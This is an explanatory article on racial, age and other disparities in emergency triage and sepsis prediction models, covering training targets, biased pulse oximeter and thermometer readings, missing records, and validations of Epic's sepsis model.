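Admission is an attractive target for a triage model because the triage nurse does not decide it. Hospitals also record it for every visit, and predicting it at arrival helps them find a bed sooner.

Physicians decide whom to admit, and they admit some groups much more than others. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, used 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess from 2011 to 2019. Black patients made 26.2% of the visits and accounted for 12.1% of the admissions, while White patients made 59.7% of the visits and accounted for 78.5% of the admissions. This works out at about 14 admissions per 100 visits for Black patients and 39 for White patients. Much of that difference may be legitimate. Admitted patients were on average 12 years older than those sent home, and White patients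 would need admission more often if they are older than Black patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, as they were at Mass General Brigham. A model trained on these records cannot separate the justified part of the difference from the rest. Lett and colleagues say that a model built without attention to fairness could narrow, maintain or widen existing gaps.

Evidence from children suggests that some of the difference is not justified. In *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*, researchers matched 339,400 visits to one Boston hospital on complaint, vital signs, diagnoses, triage level and many other factors. Black children still had 0.77 times White children's odds of admission, and Hispanic children had 0.80 times. The gap was clear among children on public insurance but not statistically significant among those with private insurance.

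The researchers then trained a model to predict admission. At arrival, its AUROC was 0.921, meaning that it scored a random admitted child above a random discharged child 92% of the time. Over the whole visit, it relied most heavily on the triage level, fever, time since arrival, and the distance from the child's home to the hospital. A developer might have chosen to predict admission in order to avoid the nurse's judgment, but the triage level the nurse assigned was still the most important input. Distance may partly reflect illness, since families may travel farther to a specialist hospital for a sicker child, but it also depends on where the family lives.

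The model also gave more weight to the triage level for Black children than for White children. A less urgent level lowered the prediction more for Black and Hispanic children, while a more urgent level raised it more for White children. Part of this difference may only reflect which levels each group received. Black children had 2.2 times the odds of being put at level 4, and hospitals admitted fewer than 1% of level 4 visits, so the level would sharply lower many of their predictions even if the model used it the same way for every child. Either way, when a nurse wrongly puts a Black child at level 4, the error lowers the child's predicted chance of admission, and the prediction then looks like a second opinion that supports the nurse's decision.

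### Critical illness and emergency surgery

Triage exists mainly to find patients who are about to get worse, so some developers train models on evidence that patients did get worse. A Johns Hopkins group that included the emergency physician Jeremiah Hinson built a system with three models, which predict critical illness, emergency procedures and admission. The system applies cut-offs to the three probabilities to produce a triage level. TriageGO, the Johns Hopkins tool, is this type of system.

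Emergency surgery and intensive care leave less room for physicians' habits than admission does. Surgeons will operate on almost anyone with a diagnosed ruptured appendix, whereas physicians often disagree about whether to keep a patient overnight. But emergency surgery happens only after someone has made the diagnosis, and intensive care depends on how many beds are free and who physicians think will benefit.

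Ivanov and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, object that some patients need treatment within minutes and then go home, such as those with severe allergic reactions, opioid overdoses or low blood sugar. A target built on admission or intensive care can mark such a visit as not urgent, though the patient might have died in the waiting room. They also point out that intensive care data don't help a model distinguish between levels 3, 4 and 5, and that developers have to pick the cut-offs themselves.

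Hinson thinks this approach can still reproduce past bias, and he expects a model trained on decades of decisions that favored one group to favor it too. "The algorithms have no conscience," he told Brooks (2024) in *When Relying on Historical Data, Do Not Apply Bias from Past Decisions*. The Johns Hopkins tool therefore does not use race or ethnicity. His team also checks whether its predictions are equally accurate across groups, and has found that they are in its own hospitals.

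Checking calibration by group is worth doing, but it has the same limits as the target. Suppose physicians had sent 30% of Group A to intensive care and 24% of an equally ill Group B. A model that predicted those rates would be perfectly calibrated for both groups but would understate how ill Group B was.

### What happened when the target was cost

The best-known example of this failure comes from outside the emergency department. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for care-management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing help and appointments. The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. The 2019 journal article that reported the problem does not name the product, but a news report in the AI Incident Database identifies the developer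 as Optum.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital with their health records. The algorithm was close to fair at predicting cost, its target. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that enrolled patients automatically, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that score, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% if equally ill patients had received equal scores.

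The two results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients. On average, a Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore understate how sick Black patients were. All of these patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other causes, including other obstacles to getting care, distrust of the health system and how physicians treat Black patients.

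Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same patients, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. Each model also predicted the other two targets reasonably well, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one. A hospital could repeat the experiment on a triage tool with little effort by training the same model on admission, intensive care and corrected triage levels, then comparing which patients each version rates as urgent.

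After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it reproduced the result on 3.7 million patients. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the training target, combining health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The remaining bias may be larger than this suggests, because a chronic condition enters the record only after a clinician diagnoses it.

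The ESI can lead developers to train a triage model on something close to cost, because levels 3, 4 and 5 depend on how many kinds of resources staff will use. A model trained to predict recorded resource use will learn how much hospitals have done for each group. Imaging and intravenous drugs both count as resources. In the Boston children's data, Hispanic children had 0.78 times the odds of imaging, and Black children 0.76 times the odds of intravenous drugs, compared with otherwise similar White children.

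### Predicting the result of a heart-attack test

Mullainathan and Obermeyer, two of the researchers from the cost study, used a better target in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019). They examined 246,265 emergency visits to one large hospital to see how well physicians chose whom to test for a heart attack. Using the patients whom physicians had tested, they trained a model to predict whether the test led to treatment of a blocked artery. A model trained to predict which patients physicians tested would have learned the physicians' habits.

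Judged by the model's predictions, physicians tested many patients who were very unlikely to benefit and left many high-risk patients untested. Among tested patients, about 1% of tests led to treatment in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk, against 55% in the highest tenth. By the study's estimate, 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life they gained. Physicians tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest of five risk bands. Among the untested patients with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% had a late-diagnosed heart attack, had a dangerous heart rhythm or died within 30 days. Guidelines recommend considering a test once that risk reaches 2%.

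Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered that physicians might be right where they disagreed with the model, because physicians see things it doesn't, such as the patient's appearance and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The model's predictions for untested high-risk patients implied 2,738 more positive tests, an implausible ten times the number physicians had found in the same sample. When the researchers added ECG data for the patients who had it, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them. A tool built directly from the first model would have flagged far too many patients.

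To find out whether more testing would help, the study compared triage shifts that send more patients for testing with shifts that send fewer, since patients do not choose their shift. High-risk patients who arrived on the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year than those on the shifts that tested least, a reduction of roughly a third. Lower-risk patients had no measurable benefit. This is better evidence than a comparison of predictions with records, because it bears on whether acting on the prediction would save lives.

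In the study, physicians tested women and older patients slightly more than their predicted risk merited, and Hispanic patients slightly less. The finding on women may be misleading, because the researchers counted a test as positive only if the patient then had a stent (a metal tube that holds an artery open) or bypass surgery. They reasoned that cardiologists treat the blockages they find. But if cardiologists treat women less readily than men with the same blockage, a model trained to predict this outcome will understate women's risk and make tests on women look wasteful.

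Developers have to define even a heart attack before they can train a model to predict it. In a later slide presentation, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer offers two candidates for the variable a model should predict: troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and a particular pattern on the ECG. Each would identify a somewhat different set of patients.

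### Outcomes that depend on care

Clinicians influence outcome targets too, although people often defend these targets as neutral because outcomes happen to patients, whereas triage levels are opinions. Clinicians decide on admission and intensive care, and triage itself alters outcomes. If a nurse sends a patient with a serious infection straight to a bed, antibiotics may start in time to keep that patient out of intensive care, and the record then shows a patient who was never critically ill.

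If nurses give Group A priority more often, its records will look healthier than its patients were on arrival. Group B's patients will wait longer and deteriorate more often, so their records will look worse. A model trained on those records would rate Group B as riskier, which would partly make up for the nurses' bias. Physicians who are slow to send Group B patients to intensive care would have the opposite effect, making that group look less sick in the records. A developer who sees only the final figures can't tell which effect is larger, so it isn't safe to assume that an outcome target always works against the group that nurses underrate. Sepsis diagnoses add another complication because patients who aren't tested can't be diagnosed.

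Outcomes also don't reflect what the nurse knew at the time, as Guerra-Adames and colleagues note. A model trained on outcomes learns which patients did badly, but the right triage level depends on which patients appeared to be at risk when they were triaged. The corrected scores in the KATE study are better in this respect because clinicians based them only on what was known at triage.

Death comes closest to a neutral target. Mullainathan and Obermeyer took deaths from Social Security records, so they could count patients who never came back to the same hospital, and physicians' habits don't affect what counts as a death. But deaths are rare. Only 1.1% of the untested patients in their study had an adverse event of any kind within 30 days, and death was one of three kinds. If one visit in 200 ends in death, a hospital with 100,000 visits has 500 deaths to train a model on, and perhaps a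 few dozen in a smaller group of patients. Deaths also come after treatment, so they reflect unequal care as well as illness. And many urgent patients are in no danger of dying. Someone with a kidney stone belongs near the front of the queue because of the pain, but a model trained only on deaths would put that person near the back.

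## Faulty readings and missing records

Even with an ideal training target, a triage tool depends on what staff measure and record at the front desk. If those inputs are less accurate or less complete for one group, the tool can apply the same formula to everyone and still rank that group's patients too low. The evidence is strongest for blood oxygen readings and more limited for temperature and medical history.

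### Missed low oxygen

A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, shines red and infrared light through the tissue and estimates oxygen saturation from how much of each the blood absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs some of the light. Researchers check the device against arterial blood drawn at about the same time. If the blood's saturation is below 88% but the oximeter shows a reassuring 92% or more, they call this occult hypoxemia.

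The review *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* includes a study by Henry and colleagues, who estimated the probability of occult hypoxemia at 6.2% for Black hospital patients and 3.6% for White patients. Other studies in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* found it two or three times as often in Black patients as in White ones. Much of this evidence comes from intensive care, but *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* reports the same pattern on ordinary wards in US veterans' hospitals. Clinicians mostly draw arterial blood from patients they are already worried about, so the rates are probably lower among people who walk into an emergency department.

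Most of these studies used race as a stand-in for skin tone. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone with a light meter in 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. They compared 11,018 readings from five fingertip oximeters, which the National Health Service had given people to use at home during the covid-19 pandemic, with arterial blood measurements. At the same true saturation, the devices read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in patients with light skin. But when the true saturation was 92% or lower, the share of readings above 94% ranged across devices from 1.2% to 26.9% for patients with light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for patients with dark skin. Patients with light skin had more false alarms.

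A gap of about one point can matter this much because many patients are close to the cut-off. Suppose an oximeter's readings average 90% for patients whose true saturation is 90%, and about two-thirds of the readings fall within two points of that. About 23% of these patients will have readings of 92% or more. In a second group with the same true saturation but readings that average one point higher, about 40% will.

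Two studies seem to contradict this. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) summarizes the first, which compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco. The oximeters typically read 1.7 points too low, and the error was smaller in patients with darker skin. But 20% of readings were too high, and patients with dark skin were more likely to have them. This fits the English results, in which oximeters read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones. A small upward shift in patients with dark skin therefore makes the device more accurate when they are well and less accurate when they are ill.

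The second, *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, found no clinically significant difference by skin pigmentation at one hospital using one advanced device. However, 90% of its measurements came from patients at the lighter end of its skin-tone scale, so it could easily have missed a problem at the darker end.

### What regulators have done

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first warned about oximeter accuracy in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. It published nonbinding draft guidance in January 2025, after missing its target of fiscal 2024. In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to test devices on more people, assess their skin tone both by eye and by instrument, and label devices that perform comparably across skin tones. It also recommends that makers of oximeters already on sale check them and send in the data. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance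 on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the agency put the final version among its second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027, meaning it will publish the guidance if resources permit.

Martin and colleagues doubt that the draft is strict enough. It would allow a 1.5-point difference in average error between light and dark skin, which is at the top of the range they found. The international standard for oximeters is much weaker, requiring tests on only 10 people and including no skin-tone requirement. Its measure of accuracy is a single figure, the accuracy root mean square, which combines systematic and random error. Random error dominates that figure, so it hardly changed with skin tone even where the rate of missed low oxygen rose severalfold. Manufacturers still advertise the figure. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip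 Sensor*, reports 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a newly cleared sensor. A hospital choosing a device for triage would learn more from the share of low saturations each device misses in each skin-tone group.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong triage level

The ESI tells the nurse to reconsider a level 3 patient whose oxygen saturation is below 92%. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 90% but the oximeter shows 93%. If the patient is also breathing 26 times a minute, the breathing rate still prompts the nurse to reconsider. But if the patient is breathing 18 times a minute with a pulse of 96, saturation is the only vital sign outside the limits, and the oximeter shows it as within them. A nurse who follows the scale correctly then leaves the patient at level 3.

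The clinicians who corrected triage levels for KATE worked from recorded vital signs, so they too would have read 93% and agreed with level 3. Audits that match patients on vital signs, such as the one by Coggan and colleagues, will tend to understate any gap in how nurses treat Black and White patients, because when both show 93%, the Black patient is sicker on average.

Software that applies a fixed cut-off will repeat the nurse's error every time. The effect of the error depends on how the rule uses the reading. The early warning score NEWS gives three points for a saturation of 91% or lower and two points for 92% or 93%, so our patient loses one point. Under the ESI, the patient loses the only prompt to move up to a more urgent level. Sleep medicine has a similar problem. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which scoring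 by oxygen levels found roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events defined by airflow in Black participants than in White participants.

### Missed fevers

Nurses often take temperatures with a forehead thermometer because it is quick. ACP Hospitalist's *Forehead thermometers may be less accurate than oral thermometers in Black patients* (2022) summarizes a study of adults with suspected infection at four hospitals, where staff had taken each patient's forehead and oral temperatures within an hour of each other. In 2,031 Black patients, forehead readings averaged only 0.07°C lower than oral readings, but forehead thermometers detected a fever in 10.1% of patients and oral thermometers in 13.2%. In 2,344 White patients, forehead thermometers detected a fever in 10.8% and oral thermometers in 10.2%.

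The gap was wider among patients measured in their first hour at the hospital, the period that matters for triage. Of 265 Black patients, about 95 had a fever when measured by mouth and 62 when measured at the forehead. The 281 White patients again showed little difference. These patients may not be typical, because staff have more reason to take a second temperature when they doubt the first. The researchers could not tell whether the device or the way staff used it caused the gap.

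Oral thermometers miss fevers too. In a study of 987 emergency patients that NEJM Journal Watch describes, oral readings caught only 37% of the fevers that rectal readings showed, while forehead readings caught 71%. So we can't tell from the first study how many fevers either method missed. But oral readings rarely showed a fever that rectal readings did not, so most of the extra fevers that oral readings showed in Black patients were probably real.

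Staff may also choose the less reliable method more often for some patients. Dunbar summarizes a study of children's emergency visits in which Black patients had 27% higher odds of getting only a forehead reading. Among 1,526 paired readings, 26% disagreed about whether the child had a fever or an abnormally low temperature, though the readings in some pairs were taken half an hour apart and some children had taken a fever-reducing drug in between.

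The ESI's vital-sign limits for adults do not include temperature, so this error may affect software more than the nurse's scale. NEWS gives points for fever, TriageGO uses temperature as an input, and many sepsis alerts require a fever. "If fevers are going undetected, then alerts are not being activated," Bhavani, one of the researchers, said in a statement from Emory University (2022). A hospital that adds such an alert could therefore create a disparity that its triage scale did not have.

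### Empty problem lists

A problem list is the part of the electronic record where clinicians enter a patient's conditions by hand, and they often leave it incomplete. Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, tested how these gaps affect a model patterned on TriageGO. The model's inputs are age, sex, manner of arrival, vital signs, complaint and the problem list. It stores each condition as 1 if it is on the list and 0 if it is not, so a patient without a condition and a patient whose condition nobody has diagnosed both get a 0.

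The researchers used 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital by Black and non-Hispanic White adults. They trained the model on 70% of the data and tested it twice on the rest, first with each patient's list of diagnoses at arrival and then with the list at the end of the visit. Everything else stayed the same, so any change in the predictions came from the added diagnoses. The table gives the results for admission, one of the three outcomes the model predicts.

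| | Black patients, list at arrival | Black patients, completed list | White patients, list at arrival | White patients, completed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Admitted patients the model missed | 41.7% | 27.3% | 38.5% | 22.6% |
| Patients sent home whom it flagged | 19.9% | 22.6% | 26.4% | 31.6% |

The missing diagnoses clearly made the model less accurate for both groups. But completing the lists did not narrow the gap in missed admissions, which went from about three points to nearly five, a change small enough to be due to chance. Teeple and colleagues conclude that empty lists probably don't cause large racial gaps in this model.

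This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the experiment could only measure the effect of gaps in the list that someone later filled, and some were never filled. The list was empty at arrival in about 36% of visits in both groups, and at the end it was still empty in 24.1% of visits by Black patients and 20.3% of visits by White patients. Staff had less opportunity to add to Black patients' lists, because Black patients were more likely than White patients to leave without being seen (15.1% against 12.6%) and to go home from the emergency department (61.9% against 51.6%).

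The difference may also have more innocent explanations. The Black patients were on average five years younger, so they may have had fewer conditions to record. Some White patients may have traveled to Johns Hopkins for specialist care and arrived with little history there. Some diagnoses arose during the visit, too late to be known at triage, but the results held when the researchers left out newly added diagnoses of sepsis and sudden kidney failure. The study covers one hospital, and two of its researchers are entitled to royalties from TriageGO.

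### Little prior care, limited English

Averages over all patients can hide how an incomplete record affects one person. Two patients with heart failure might arrive with the same breathlessness and vital signs, but one has a cardiologist in the same health system and the other has not seen a doctor for years. Only the first patient's record lists heart failure, so the model gives the second patient a lower risk. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, completing the lists cut missed admissions by about a third for Black patients and two-fifths for White patients, which suggests how much a missing history can matter.

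Entries on the list also reflect how much contact a patient has had with doctors. The Johns Hopkins model treated recorded high blood pressure as a sign of lower risk, although the condition is harmful. One possible reason is that people with this diagnosis on file tend to have someone managing their health. A patient with untreated high blood pressure and no doctor wouldn't get that reduction, but would also lack other entries that might raise the score.

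*Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025) cites a review of 107 prediction tools built on electronic records, of which 49 did not account for missing data. Developers commonly fill in a normal value for a laboratory test that nobody ordered, which adds a further error if physicians test some groups less. Counting blanks is a useful check, but it misses an undiagnosed illness if the model stores it as "no". *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) reports that a health system's model for predicting emergency visits was least sensitive for Hispanic patients and those in the "other" race group, although its inputs were at most 7.4% blank overall.

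Details of the complaint can also be lost when patients have limited English. Joseph and colleagues noted that nurses may cut an interview short when interpreting takes up the time. If a patient doesn't get to describe pressure in the chest that spreads to the jaw, the nurse may record only "chest pain" or "feels unwell", and a model then gives that patient the average risk of everyone with the vaguer complaint. A nurse who can't get a clear story may choose a more urgent level to be safe, which might help explain why Kaiser's patients with another main language did slightly better than English speakers. Teeple and colleagues compared only Black and non-Hispanic White patients, so their experiment does not show how much accuracy a model loses this way.

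### When a model can compensate

A nurse applying the ESI has to use the same 92% limit for everyone. A model fitted to outcomes does not. In the San Francisco study, falsely high readings were more likely in patients with diabetes, high blood pressure, diseased arteries, a history of smoking, low body temperature or weak blood flow in the finger. Several of these are in the medical record. If past patients who showed 93% and had such conditions often became critically ill, a model can learn to trust 93% less in similar patients, even if nobody tells it that oximeters err. Few nurses could weigh all that in two minutes. (Whether to give the model the patient's race for the same purpose is a separate dispute.)

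A model can correct errors that run in one direction, but not random ones. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (2026) uses an earlier study's estimates of both. Readings averaged 1.16 points too high in Black patients, with a standard deviation (a measure of scatter) of 4.48 points, and 0.44 points too high in White patients, with a standard deviation of 3.80. If errors follow a bell curve, a Black patient who shows 94% has a 14% chance of a true saturation below 88%. That is the chance of falling more than (94 − 88 − 1.16) / 4.48 = 1.08 standard deviations below the average. For a White patient the chance is 7%. If a model learned each group's average error perfectly and subtracted it, about 9% of Black patients and 6% of White patients with a corrected reading of 94% would still have a saturation below 88%. Setting the alarm to go off at a higher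 reading for Black patients would catch more of those with low saturation, but it would also cause more false alarms.

The model also needs a training target that the faulty reading did not affect. If developers train it on nurses' triage levels, level 3 is treated as correct for the patient who showed 93%. Intensive care admission is a better target, but the reading may have affected that too, because physicians may have seen it when deciding whom to admit.

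A model's learned corrections may no longer work after a change of equipment. The five devices in Martin and colleagues' study differed so much that a correction suited to one could be badly wrong for another. If a hospital buys new oximeters and its records don't state which device took each reading, the model will keep correcting for the old ones.

A nurse who doubts a reading or a history can get better information, and more training data does not give an algorithm this ability. The nurse can warm the patient's hand and try another finger, take an oral temperature, ask for an arterial blood sample or call an interpreter. Software could help by identifying the patients whose readings or histories are least reliable and prompting the nurse to check them, instead of scoring those patients as if the data were reliable.

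## How well sepsis alerts work, and for which patients

Sepsis alerts use the same vital signs and medical histories as triage tools, plus laboratory results as they are added to the record. Hospitals have installed them far more widely than triage software, so they provide more evidence on how prediction software treats different groups of patients. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe Epic's sepsis model as perhaps the most widely deployed machine-learning model in health care.

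### From score to alert

The Epic model gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Suppose a woman arrives at noon with a cough and a slightly fast pulse, and first scores 8. Her blood pressure then falls, and her score rises to 20. At 1:30 the laboratory reports a high white-cell count, and her score reaches 38. If the hospital's threshold is 35, the software raises an alert.

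Hospitals decide who receives the alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers two Houston emergency departments where a message interrupted nurses and physicians when they opened the patient's chart. At the University of California San Diego, which uses a different model, only nurses receive the alert. They can answer that they suspect no infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a physician immediately.

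The choice of alert threshold can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested a Duke University model on records from an emergency department in Akron, Ohio. A very low threshold would have caught 99% of sepsis cases but raised 147 alerts a day, of which 2% were correct. A higher threshold would have caught 84% of cases with 29 alerts a day, of which about 20% were correct.

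### Who counts as a sepsis case

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis, so researchers apply a set of rules to patients' records afterwards. Most recent studies use the Sepsis-3 criteria, which an international panel published in 2016. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied them in these steps.

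1. Look for a suspected infection. A clinician must have ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid, and the patient must have received at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it.
2. Look for organ failure. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives points for trouble with the lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and consciousness. The patient's total must have changed by at least two points from its starting value.
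3. Check the timing. The organ failure must fall between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.
4. Record the first moment at which the patient met the criteria, and discard every score after that, because a score that rises once sepsis is established predicts nothing.

The first step counts only patients whom clinicians cultured and treated, so it leaves out anyone whose sepsis they never suspected.

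The number of sepsis cases counted varies widely with the definition used. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same 198,494 encounters (visits or hospital stays) at Mass General Brigham. There were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition, and 2,366 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules. The same model had an AUROC of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively, so accuracy figures from studies with different definitions are hard to compare.

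### The first Epic model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The 2021 University of Michigan study *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 hospitalizations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts on 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Clinicians could have learned something new from the alert in only about 7% of sepsis cases, the 183 in which it fired and the patient had not received timely antibiotics.

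Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the training target. In the University of Michigan IHPI news release *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it, but "we know that clinicians miss sepsis," Singh said.

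The model also used antibiotics as an input, so physicians' biases could affect its scores in a way that no check on race or sex would reveal. If a physician underestimates how ill a patient is and doesn't prescribe antibiotics, that patient can get a lower score than an equally ill patient who was prescribed them. Dutta and colleagues cite a later analysis in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

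Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic disputed the Michigan study, objecting that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. A higher threshold would have produced fewer, but it would also have missed even more than the 67% of cases missed in the study. Ostermayer and colleagues also describe the study's threshold of 6 as the value Epic recommended.

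### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, which adds together the results of many small decision trees, and hospitals can refit it to data from their own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues, a team that included two researchers from the 2021 Michigan study, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Each health system had tuned the model and was already using it to alert staff. The researchers compared the health systems at whatever threshold caught 60% of the sepsis cases included in the analysis.

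| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory (six hospitals) | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for want of a blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
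| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUROC at these sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 also depended less on clinicians' suspicions. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis). Dutta and colleagues saw a larger drop at Mass General Brigham, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they excluded scores from after the first lactate order.

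False alarms remain a serious problem. At these thresholds, three to seven patients without sepsis triggered an alert for every patient with it. Staff may stop reading alerts that are often wrong. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the first model's alerts in 2023.

The 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the model catches, because it leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of evaluation and had no blood count yet. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that first hour if there is no blood count, because they vary too much. If the excluded patients count as missed, the alert caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan (60% of the 69.9% not excluded) and 54% at Emory. Counting them as missed may overstate the harm, since many were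 probably ill enough for staff to start treatment without an alert.

The exclusion could still hide a difference between groups. Wong and colleagues say that hospitals vary in how quickly they can draw and process a blood sample. Within one hospital, patients whom the nurse puts at level 3 may also wait longer for a blood test than patients at more urgent levels. An alert that needs the result would then start later for patients whose urgency the nurse had underrated.

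### Equal AUROCs, unequal misses

Wong and colleagues also audited fairness by age, sex, race and ethnicity, reporting each group's sepsis rate, typical score and AUROC. They found that accuracy closely followed the group's sepsis rate. Black patients accounted for 25% of the sepsis cases but about 39% of the encounters without sepsis. The difference may be because Black patients were younger, or because hospitals recorded fewer of their sepsis cases.

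The audit gives no sign that the model is much worse at ranking patients within any group, which is reassuring. But hospitals raise alerts at a single threshold for everyone, and AUROC does not depend on the threshold. If every patient in one group, ill or well, scored ten points lower, that group's AUROC would not change, but fewer of its ill patients would trigger an alert.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, without tuning, on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals. The model ran silently, so its scores could not influence staff. The table shows the results at a threshold of 25, which Epic had suggested for a first evaluation.

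| Group | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35.2% | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 58.9% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67.1% | 13.7% |
| Men | 555 | 0.86 | 64.7% | 15.6% |
| Women | 494 | 0.86 | 58.9% | 13.4% |
| White | 775 | 0.84 | 63.1% | 14.3% |
| Asian | 93 | 0.85 | 59.1% | 13.2% |
| Black | 77 | 0.89 | 59.7% | 16.3% |
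| Other race | 97 | 0.90 | 56.7% | 16.7% |

The alert had its highest AUROC and positive predictive value in the youngest patients, but it missed almost two-thirds of their sepsis cases. It caught twice as large a share of cases in the oldest group, but it also gave false alarms for about a third of the older patients without sepsis. Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, so giving young adults lower scores is not necessarily a mistake. But with a single threshold for all ages, that difference in risk leads to a large difference in who gets a warning.

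The racial differences are much smaller, and Tuttle and colleagues describe performance as similar across races. AUROC was higher for Black patients than for White patients, but sensitivity was about three points lower. With only 77 sepsis cases among Black patients, the margin of error on the sensitivity difference is about 11 points either way. The gap of almost six points between men and women is at the edge of what chance could produce.

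Differences in an alert's accuracy by age could also lead to differences by race. In the Mass General Brigham triage study by Joseph and colleagues, the median Black patient was 15 years younger than the median White patient. If an alert misses more sepsis in young adults, it will tend to miss more in any group whose patients are younger, even if race has no separate effect on the scores.

The four health systems in the larger study had 1,824 Black and 4,782 White patients with sepsis. Those existing data would be enough to estimate the gap in sensitivity between the two groups to within about three points, using each system's own threshold. Measuring sensitivity would answer the question that matters most to a patient in the waiting room, which is how likely the alert is to go off if they are developing sepsis.

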